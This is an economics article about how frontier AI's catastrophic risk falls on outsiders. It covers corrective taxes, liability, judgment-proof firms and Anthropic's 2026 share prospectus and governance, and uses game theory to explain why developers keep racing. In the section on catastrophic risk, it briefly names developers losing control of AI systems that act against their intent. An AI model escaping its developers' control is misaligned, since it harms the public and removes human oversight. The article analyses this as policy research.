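# Externalities in AI development: who bears the risk of frontier AI, and how regulation has responded

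## What an externality is and how law can correct one

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in deciding on it. Economists use the idea to explain how a well-run business that breaks no law can still leave the world worse off. The idea is now also commonly used to describe the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that build the most capable systems keep much of the gain, while a disaster would mostly harm outsiders. The theory is much older than AI and developed around smoke, explosives and car accidents.

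A factory owner pays for coal and wages, and so takes them into account, but pays nothing for the illnesses that the factory's smoke causes downwind. Suppose a day's production earns a profit of $500 and does $1,000 of damage to the neighbours. The private return (the net gain to the person who decides) is $500, while the social return (the net gain to everyone, including that person) is -$500. The owner runs the factory anyway, because the private return is positive. Externalities can also be good. For example, a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, but the beekeeper gets no share of the apples and so keeps fewer hives than the two neighbours together would want.

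Internalising a cost means making the person who decides bear it. Governments can tax the harm, leave the parties to bargain over it, make the injurer pay after the event, or require precautions beforehand.

### Taxes and bargains

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the British economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity does to others. A factory that owes $1,000 for each day of smoke will shut down, install a filter or pay the tax, whichever costs it least. The state has to estimate the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability), but it does not need to know what precautions cost or what the activity is worth to the firm. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, counts this as the tax's great advantage.

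The tax also works on harms that may never happen. In Shavell's example, a release of pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage, so the expected harm is $10,000. A firm with $100,000 in assets can pay a tax of that amount, though it could pay only a tenth of the damage if it occurred.

The risk of an AI catastrophe is hard to estimate. Doctors can count the illnesses that smoke causes, but there is no record from which to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) include catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with higher electricity prices and lost jobs, and they name measurement as one of the main obstacles to taxing these externalities. Governments use lawsuits and safety rules more than corrective taxes.

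Ronald Coase stressed in a 1960 article that the parties may not need the government to set a price. Suppose the smoke does $1,000 of harm and a scrubber costing $100 would stop it. Even with no law against smoke, the neighbours could offer the factory any sum between $100 and $1,000 to install the scrubber, and both sides would gain. If the law instead gave the neighbours a right to clean air, the factory would buy the scrubber itself. The factory installs the scrubber either way, and the law determines only who pays. This result, the Coase theorem, holds only where nothing stops the parties from making a deal.

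Something usually prevents the parties from reaching a bargain. Shavell notes that victims may not know that they are at risk or who will injure them, and that even two parties who know each other may bluff until they reach deadlock. Bargaining is harder when the harm is spread over many people. If 10,000 households share $1,000 of harm, each has ten cents at stake, which is too little to justify attending a meeting, and each would prefer that the others paid. Billions of people at risk could not all negotiate together. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, adds that people not yet born cannot bargain, vote, buy insurance or sue. Governments face a similar problem. A country that pays to lower a worldwide risk also protects every other country, so each has reason to wait for another to pay.

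### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Liability discourages harm by threatening to make injurers pay for it afterward. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if it breached its duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that negligence is the usual rule and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

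The economic case for liability rests on a short piece of algebra. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm if the accident happens. Society wants the smallest possible total of

x + p(x) × L.

Under strict liability, a company pays for both its care and the accidents it causes, so minimizing its own expected costs also minimizes the total, and self-interest leads it to the right level of care. Negligence can produce the same level of care if courts set the required standard correctly, because a company that falls short must pay for the accidents as well. But negligence does less to limit the amount of activity. A careful company owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care, so it will run more trains or blast more rock than it would if it had to pay for them.

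All of this assumes that the company can pay. An injurer is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause, and then the threat of a lawsuit deters too little. In the standard example, from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Another example in the paper is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and once it has built the plant, it may spend too little on safety.

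The size of the second effect depends on W, the company's reachable assets, which are the most a court could collect. If W is less than L, the company minimises x + p(x) × W. If W is a tenth of L, a safety measure has to cut the probability of an accident by ten times as much per dollar to be worth buying for the company.

Insurance alone does not solve the problem. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else, so buying less cover, or none, is rational. The negligence rule helps somewhat, because taking proper care removes all liability, which gives people more reason to be careful than strict liability does. But people whose assets are below some level still save money by being careless.

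### When safety rules do better

A safety rule applies before any harm occurs. For example, the state can require every factory to fit a scrubber and bar any factory without one from running. The rule binds poor and rich companies equally, and nobody has to win a lawsuit first. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four considerations for choosing between such rules and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

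Liability often has an advantage over regulation because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own process. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows that a regulator who cannot tell dangerous companies from safe ones must set one standard for all, and that the best such standard fits a company of average risk. The safest companies then take too many precautions and the most dangerous take too few. Regulation can be better where the regulator knows something about a hazard that the companies underestimate.

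The case for rules is stronger when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, as explained above, and when they are unlikely to be sued. Victims may not sue if the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace to its source, as with many risks to health and the environment. In Shavell's model, if q is the chance of a suit, the company weighs an expected cost of only p × q × min(L, W), where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

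Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 1994, makes this point about very unlikely events in particular. Lawsuits are expensive when they do occur, however. Shavell reports estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

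For a rare catastrophe, the four considerations conflict. Low running costs favor liability. Knowledge may favor it too, at least in AI. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the law student Ben Gil Friedman (2025) argues that the companies have more expertise than the regulators, and that a rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Ability to pay favors regulation, and it seems the weightiest of the four here, because saving on inspectors is worth little if a lawsuit would recover only a small fraction of the loss. Shavell concluded that activities involving serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

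Most countries use rules and liability together, and Shavell finds that this is often best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, liability leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it, and the minimum can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. This result doesn't hold if companies' assets, or their chance of being sued, are small enough. No company then does more than the minimum, so liability adds nothing and the level of care depends entirely on where the regulator has set the standard. Shavell also assumes that the regulator knows how the possible harms are spread across the industry, which is hard to know for a new technology.

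### The decision rule

These pieces combine into a simple test of when a company's interest and society's come apart. A company that cares only about money goes ahead with a risky project if

**B > p × min(L, W).**

Society gains from the project only if

**B + S > p × L.**

B is the company's gain, S is the gain to others, p is the probability of a disaster, L is the harm a disaster would cause, and W is the company's assets available to pay damages. The two tests differ because the company leaves out S, which it cannot charge for, and any part of L above W, which it could not pay.

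Suppose Shavell's polluter has $100,000 in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the company's expected liability is only $1,000 because it can't pay more than it has. It would therefore go ahead with a project worth $4,000 to itself and $2,000 to everyone else, at an expected net loss to society of $4,000.

The omissions have opposite effects, so the company is not always too bold. When L is larger than W, it can wrongly go ahead only if S is smaller than p × (L − W), the expected harm that nobody will pay for. If S is larger than that, the company may instead wrongly hold back. Much of the dispute over regulating AI comes down to which of these quantities is larger. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and thinks disaster very unlikely can accept the externality argument and still want fewer restraints.

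A large S also affects the choice of remedy. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that because courts make mistakes, the risk of a wrong judgment deters companies from useful work. Society loses out when that work would have benefited it more than the company. They argue that it may then be better to set safety standards in advance and reduce the penalties on companies that comply, or in some cases drop their liability altogether.

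The rule is simplified in that it assumes someone will certainly sue and ignores motives other than money. Executives also have reputations to lose and would face the same disaster as everyone else, which should make them more careful than the formula implies. The weakest point is p, which the rule treats as known. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median answer for the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. These are opinions, since there is no record of past cases to base them on. Managers who sincerely believe the chance is much lower will go ahead without thinking they are doing anything wrong.

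### Catastrophic risk from frontier AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss. Friedman describes two main ways such harm could happen. People might use AI to design biological weapons or to knock out power grids and financial networks. Developers might also lose control of a system that behaves differently from what they intended, after armies and other institutions have come to rely on it.

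Friedman illustrates the possible size of L with two disasters unrelated to AI. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A very rich company might conceivably pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, and liability would then keep most of its effect, but no company could pay for a pandemic.

As Leigh explains in the Australian Treasury lecture, extinction is a different kind of loss from wars and depressions because economies could not recover from it. He cites a 2025 model by the economist Charles Jones that gives no weight to future generations and counts only what people now alive would pay to lower their own risk of death from AI. Even so, the baseline version justifies spending more than 8% of national income a year to reduce that risk. Liability can do nothing in this case, whatever the developer's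 assets, because a lawsuit needs a surviving plaintiff and a court. Only measures that take effect beforehand, such as taxes and safety rules, could change what the developer does.

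## Who bears the risk at a frontier AI company: Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, filed on October 26, 2026, to sell shares to the public. A company that wants to list in the United States must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, describing the "risk factors" that could cost investors money. Harm to other people belongs there only if it might also hurt the company. The S-1 is therefore a rare written account of which dangers a frontier developer thinks could cost it money.

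### What Anthropic told investors

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk warnings in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, which runs to more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Facebook, now Meta, went public.

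Much of this concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers. But Anthropic wrote that its own people, outside researchers and regulators had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse or weaponise such systems or let them act with little supervision. Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards are incomplete, that people have already got round them, and that its best models could give real help to someone developing chemical or biological weapons.

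Two other warnings bear more directly on who pays. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the first, in which Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. In the decision rule's terms, the company expects that L, the harm from a disaster, could far exceed what anyone could pay.

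Anthropic also warned investors that delaying, restricting or cancelling a model's release could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It may take these steps if its evaluations show a need for more testing. Mills found a related admission that the models' abilities may grow faster than the company can develop and test safety measures for them. Anthropic could therefore lose customers by doing extra testing, while most of the people the testing protects are neither customers nor shareholders.

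Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). They have a legal reason to do so, because shareholders who were warned find it harder to sue. Listing a risk does not show how probable it is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the prospectus instead understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. The remarks about insurers and competitors are probably more reliable, since they describe business conditions that Anthropic knows at first hand.

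Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, observed that the prospectus presents job losses, rogue AI agents and catastrophe only as possible costs to Anthropic (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). Nobody has to file an equivalent document for the people who might be harmed.

### The offering, and what a court could collect

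Investors bought shares despite the warnings. Anthropic (2026) sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. When the two sales closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that they totaled $119.5 billion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

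That market value is a generous figure for W, the assets a court could reach. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but accident victims can't normally claim shareholders' houses or savings. W would be much lower than the market value, because the share price would collapse as soon as investors learned of the disaster. Cash is a more cautious measure. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, and the share sale added about $118 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $250 billion. Victims would also compete for that money with Anthropic's computing suppliers, whom it has promised about $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate.

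### A worked example

Suppose a company of Anthropic's size is deciding whether to release a new model. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values for a real model:

- The company's gain, B, is $40 billion.
- The gain to others, S, is $20 billion.
- The probability of a disaster, p, is 0.5%.
- The harm from a disaster, L, is $16 trillion, the estimated cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.
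- The company's reachable assets, W, are $1.75 trillion.

| | The company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Expected loss | 0.5% × $1.75 trillion = $8.75 billion | 0.5% × $16 trillion = $80 billion |
| Expected result | +$31.25 billion | −$20 billion |

The company releases the model, expecting to gain about $31 billion, while the expected loss to society as a whole is $20 billion. This happens even though the example assumes that victims always sue, always win and take everything the company has.

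The result holds for a range of p around 0.5%. With the other numbers fixed, society should want the release only if the chance of disaster is below 0.375% ($60 billion divided by $16 trillion), while a company that cares only about money wants it at any chance below about 2.3% ($40 billion divided by $1.75 trillion). Between those two figures, the company makes the wrong choice. If W is the $250 billion in cash instead, the company's limit rises to 16%.

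The result depends heavily on S, the gain to others, however. If S is more than $40 billion, the total gain exceeds the $80 billion expected loss and society is better off with the release. The company's calculation doesn't change, because it never included S. It still leaves out about $71 billion of expected harm that the company could not pay for, so the externality is as large as before, but the company's selfish decision is now also the right one for society. Showing that a developer imposes a large uncompensated risk on outsiders is therefore not enough to show that it should stop, because one also has to compare that risk with the benefits outsiders receive.

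### How much of the gain a developer keeps

Evidence suggests that S is usually large. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that between 1948 and 2001, American businesses outside farming kept as profit only about 2.2% of the value of the new technology they introduced. Competitors copy an invention and prices fall, so buyers get nearly all of the benefit.

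This estimate reverses the result in the example. If $40 billion is 2.2% of the total gain, the total is about $1.8 trillion, which is much larger than the expected loss of $80 billion. Society should then accept a chance of disaster of up to about 11%, while the company would still accept no more than 2.3%. A developer facing a 5% risk would cancel a model that would leave the world better off. Private returns can be too low as well as too high, and economists have long used the same reasoning to justify public subsidies for research.

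Which error is more likely depends on the company's share of the total gain, B/(B + S), and its share of the total loss, W/L. The company is too bold if its share of the gain is larger, and too timid if its share of the loss is larger. In the original example, it keeps 67% of the gain and bears 11% of the loss. On Nordhaus's estimate, it keeps 2.2% of the gain and still bears 11% of the loss.

But the 11% figure holds only for a disaster the size of the pandemic. In a larger one, the company bears a smaller share of the loss, because W stays the same. Once L passes about $80 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year, the company bears under 2.2% of the loss and again takes too much risk, even if it keeps no more of the gain than Nordhaus's average innovator. His finding is therefore a strong objection to the externality argument if the feared harm is a very expensive accident,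 but a weak one if it is the collapse of civilization.

S also probably should not include all of a model's future benefits. Most decisions are about whether to release a model now or after more testing, and waiting only delays the benefits. Suppose the $1.8 trillion would arrive evenly over ten years, and three months of testing would remove the 0.5% risk completely. Waiting would cost society about $45 billion and avoid an expected loss of $80 billion, so the testing would be worth doing. If the testing took six months, it would cost about $91 billion, which is more than the expected loss it would avoid.

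A company without rivals would also choose the three months of testing, because its share of the delay's cost is $1 billion and it avoids $8.75 billion of expected liability. Anthropic's remark about its competitive position matters because customers may leave for a rival during those three months. If their leaving raises the delay's total cost to the company above $8.75 billion, the company will skip the testing. Society's reasons for waiting remain nearly as strong, since customers who switch to an equally useful model lose little.

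### Developers would die too

Some people say the externality argument doesn't apply to the most extreme risk, human extinction, because the people who run AI companies would die along with everyone else. On this view, a developer who continues must be underestimating the danger, so the remedy is better evidence, not taxes or lawsuits.

The objection is partly right. Fear of death does give managers a reason to be careful, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible won't respond to incentives meant for people who take it seriously. But managers who share in a disaster still bear only a tiny part of it. Anthropic's seven founders make up about a billionth of the people alive. Suppose one of them owned 1% of the company in the example and valued their own life at $1 billion. A 0.5% chance of dying would be an expected loss of $5 million to them, while their share of the company's $40 billion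 gain would be $400 million, so a fully informed and purely selfish founder would go ahead.

Ignorance is also a poor explanation in Anthropic's case, because people there have certainly thought about the odds of catastrophe, even if their estimates may be wrong. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from the company in September 2026, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague then put the odds of extinction above 10%.

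Amodei's figure is hard to reconcile with a company's decision to go ahead. If p were 10%, the company in the example would face an expected liability of $175 billion and would cancel the release out of self-interest. A company might still go ahead partly because extinction would leave nobody to collect the debt. But Amodei's figure also covers AI as a whole, including other companies' models, whereas p in the decision rule is the extra risk that one company adds by going ahead. Anthropic's managers can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and also that their own contribution to the danger is small or even negative, if they expect less careful companies to build the same systems anyway. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. That belief could be sincere and correct, but it is also very convenient for a company with $40 billion to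 gain, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

The objection doesn't apply to disasters that most people survive. The pandemic killed millions and cost trillions of dollars, but a manager of a large American company was very likely to live through it.

### What reducing the risk is worth

So far L has included only economic damage. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, the economist whose model Leigh cites, puts a value on lives by starting from the choices people make about small risks.

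The first step is the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs and from what people spend on safety. American estimates are around $10 million, which means that a typical person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death.

The second step is to apply the same rate to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over twenty years, paying about 5% of national income each year comes to roughly the same amount.

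Jones checks this against the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 the United States gave up about 4% of its national income in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice would be consistent with how the country acted then.

The third step is the hardest, because people might gladly pay $100,000 to remove a risk that money may not be able to remove. Jones therefore assumes that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that some of the risk remains however much anyone spends. The right amount to spend is the point at which one more dollar buys just a dollar's worth of extra safety. If money hardly affects the risk, that amount is close to zero. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year can be justified even if future generations count for nothing,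 but this depends on guesses about how well safety spending works, and there is very little evidence for those guesses.

Another weakness is the extrapolation from one-in-10,000 risks to 1% risks. People cannot spend more than they have, so the amount they would pay does not keep rising in proportion to the risk. But anyone who cares about their descendants would want to spend more.

A rough version of this calculation shows how much a developer's incentives can differ from society's. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that is worth $10,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, or $3.4 trillion in total, not counting anyone abroad. For the company in the example, cutting the chance of total ruin by the same amount is worth a thousandth of $1.75 trillion, or $1.75 billion. Americans therefore gain nearly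 2,000 times as much from the measure as the company that would pay for it.

### What Anthropic's corporate form changes

Everything above assumes a company that cares only about money. Anthropic's founders set it up so that it would not have to, as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) described it as set to become the most valuable company with that status. Anthropic explains on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

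This lets directors turn down profitable projects. In an ordinary company, a board that gave up $31 billion to protect strangers could expect trouble from its shareholders. But the law does not tell directors how much weight to give to strangers. Let k be the value that the board places on an outsider's dollar when a shareholder's dollar counts as one. The board then approves the project if

B + k × S > p × [W + k × (L − W)].

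With the example's numbers, the board decides against releasing the model only if k is more than about 0.61. A board that counts an outsider's dollar as 50 cents, which is remarkably unselfish by business standards, would still release it.

Outsiders cannot enforce the duty either, because Delaware's General Corporation Law lets only stockholders sue over a failure to balance these interests. In a listed company, those stockholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware also requires a regular statement on how the company has served those it affects, but Chakravorti finds that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort more than results, and proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about costs to third parties. Public benefit status adds nothing to W, so it would not increase the money available to victims after a disaster.

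The second safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have backgrounds in areas such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees from having a financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, directors appointed by the Trust first became a majority in April 2026.

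Trustees who gain nothing from B should find it easier to take L seriously, but their main power is to choose directors. Their stock carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally, and the directors they choose still have to weigh profit against the public interest.

The founders also have considerable power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that only one of the company's five classes of stock was for sale. The seven founders control a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Investors who buy shares on the stock exchange therefore cannot outvote the founders. This gives Anthropic some protection against the pressure Mills expects from investors to put growth ahead of safety, but it has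 hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for and still needs investors who are willing to lend it money or buy its shares.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could overrule the Trust, a power Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch". Mowshowitz writes that under the new structure, the founders and employees can overrule it together. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and considers the Trust a decent body for selecting the board, with little specific focus on AI safety.

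So the public's protection depends largely on the judgment of seven people who own part of the company. They may judge well, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic will not slow development of its most advanced models alone, because the company thinks a slowdown would do little good unless the rest of the industry joined in.

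## Why rival developers keep racing towards a danger they share

A developer that slows down alone loses customers and may not make anyone safer, because a rival can release a similar model soon afterwards. The worked example above left this out because it covered only one company. Economists analyse such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most game theory research on AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work as well as people can, because whoever builds it first might gain a very large advantage.

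Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of research with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models teams that cut back on safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that the model's "enmity" variable represents how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. In the model, teams with greater enmity take greater risks.

### A game with two developers

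Suppose two developers each have a powerful new model that needs more testing. Each can deploy it early or wait. The winner of the race gets 100. If anyone deploys early, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, in which each developer loses D no matter whose model caused it. If both deploy early, each has half the chance of winning. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything.

When D is 300, a developer that deploys alone expects 80% × 100 − 20% × 300 = 20. If both deploy, each expects 80% × 50 − 60 = −20. A developer that waits while its rival deploys expects −60, because it would suffer in a disaster and has no chance of the prize.

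| | D = 300 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy while the rival waits | 20 | −120 |
| Both deploy | −20 each | −160 each |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −60 | −200 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |

When D is 300, each developer does better by deploying, whether or not the other does. Deploying yields 20 rather than 0 if the other waits, and −20 rather than −60 if the other deploys. Both therefore deploy and each expects to lose 20, although they would both have been better off if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to wait doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking the promise.

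With D at 1,000, deploying alone is worse than waiting, so a developer that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. If it expects the rival to deploy, it will also deploy, because −160 is better than the −200 it would get by waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that each side in a stag hunt prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other won't. Only modest trust is required here, since a developer should wait if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will. If D were 500, it would need to be more than two-thirds sure.

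The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when D exceeds 400, because the expected loss from deploying alone is then greater than the expected gain of 80. When D is below 200, racing benefits both developers, because each expects to profit even if both deploy.

Companies may well be in that lowest range, because D includes only what the developers themselves lose. Suppose two copies of the company in the earlier example compete for the same $40 billion, with a 0.5% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt both. If both release their models, each expects $20 billion minus an expected loss of $8.75 billion, or about $11 billion. Neither wants to be stopped, and most of the $80 billion expected loss falls on other people. A government that counted its citizens' losses would have a much larger D than a company does, so it might want a truce at a level of danger where companies would still prefer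 to race.

### Why a larger shared loss may not slow anyone

It seems obvious that a terrible enough danger would stop the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Let V be the prize, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the one left behind expects

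−(1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Being first is better whenever V is more than I/π, however large D is. Likewise, in the game above, if the rival is going to deploy, joining in is worth 40 more than waiting, whether D is 300 or 1,000.

Tan calls the range of prizes that are large enough to make developers race but too small to justify the risk the "suicide region". Suppose deployment costs 8 and the chance of safety is 80%. Developers will then race for any prize above 10, but deploying is worth the risk only for prizes above 85 if D is 300, or above 260 if D is 1,000. A prize of 100 is therefore worth the risk when D is 300 but falls inside the suicide region when D is 1,000. A larger D widens the region because it raises the second threshold but not the first. The condition that Tan prints for the region to exist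 does not follow from his thresholds. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) derives the correct condition, which any chance of a disaster satisfies in a winner-takes-all race.

The result depends on which outcomes a developer compares. Tan compares only leading and following, so he assumes that somebody always deploys. With D at 1,000, he compares −120 with −200 and leaves out the 0 that each developer would get if both waited. He defends this by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should take the other's acceleration as given. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If so, a developer that races is partly responsible for its rival's acceleration. Tan's result describes what happens once trust has broken down, but doesn't show that the breakdown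 is inevitable.

Tan also assumes that a developer cannot make the world safer by holding back while its rival deploys. If each deployment instead carried a separate 20% risk, two together would carry 36%, and the shared loss would no longer cancel out when a developer compared deploying with waiting. With D at 1,000, a developer whose rival deployed would expect −328 from deploying too and −200 from waiting, so it would wait. Separate risks may be the more accurate assumption for AI models that differ in their faults.

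Developers who distrust each other's safety work have a further reason to hurry, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of causing a disaster. If D is 1,000 and a developer believes that its own model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance, getting there first is worth an extra 100, as much as the prize itself. With this premium, a larger danger speeds up the race. Tan cites Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as people who have justified competing in this way. At most one of them can be right that his model is safer than all the others'. Even the developer in the example would wait if it trusted its rival to wait, because deploying alone would be worth 90 − 100 = −10.

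Some people hope that a small disaster, or "warning shot", will persuade developers to stop in time. Tan thinks this unlikely, because a warning shot would mainly raise their estimates of D, which has cancelled out. He is right if each developer is sure that the other will deploy. But a shock that raised their estimates of D from 300 to 1,000 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt and make an agreement possible. So would a higher estimated chance of disaster. With D still at 300, a 30% chance makes deploying alone worth −20, so neither developer would want to break an agreement. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs.

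### Charging the first mover or sharing the prize

Charging only the developer that deploys is one way to change the payoffs. A rival that waited would not pay, so the charge doesn't cancel out. In the game, a developer that expects its rival to deploy gains 40 by deploying too. A charge of more than 200 after a disaster would remove that gain, because its expected cost is more than 40. With that charge and D at 300 or 1,000, waiting would be best whatever the rival did.

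Tan himself sets a higher charge of 2D, or 600 when D is 300, because he thinks society should count both players' losses from a disaster. He would make developers put up the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after a catastrophe, and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that no one could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. His two players are countries, mainly the United States and China. If they were companies, a regulator would have to add everyone else's losses to the charge.

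The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize. Tan suggests doing this through a windfall clause, a commitment to share very large profits from AI. If each side received half no matter who won, neither would gain anything by being first. With the costs and risks used above, the loser would have to receive 47% of the prize under his formula when D is 300 and 49% when D is 1,000. A company's board seems unlikely to promise a competitor that much.

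A smaller share could still help. If the loser received a third of the prize, deploying alone at a D of 300 would be worth about −7, so a developer that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. But it would still deploy if it expected its rival to deploy, so the smaller share works only between developers that have some reason to trust each other.

### When danger makes a truce stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, are more hopeful than Tan. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both receive c less, to account for the added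 risk of catastrophe.

Accelerating against a careful rival therefore pays only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 24, and both accelerate. When c is above 24, neither gains by breaking a truce, so a large enough danger makes cooperation stable.

This result is consistent with Tan's. In the RAND model, a country whose rival accelerates suffers c whatever it does, so c cancels out of its choice and it accelerates too. Mutual acceleration remains possible however large the danger becomes. The two results look opposed because Abraham and colleagues ask whether a truce could last once both sides had agreed to it, while Tan assumes there is no truce.

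Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from lesser AI systems in the meantime. A truce is easier to keep if AGI is probably still far away and careful development earns good returns until then. The second condition may not hold for companies, since Anthropic told investors that delaying a model could harm its competitive position. Each side can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat is useless if neither can see what the other is doing. The RAND team therefore stresses ways for each side to monitor the other.

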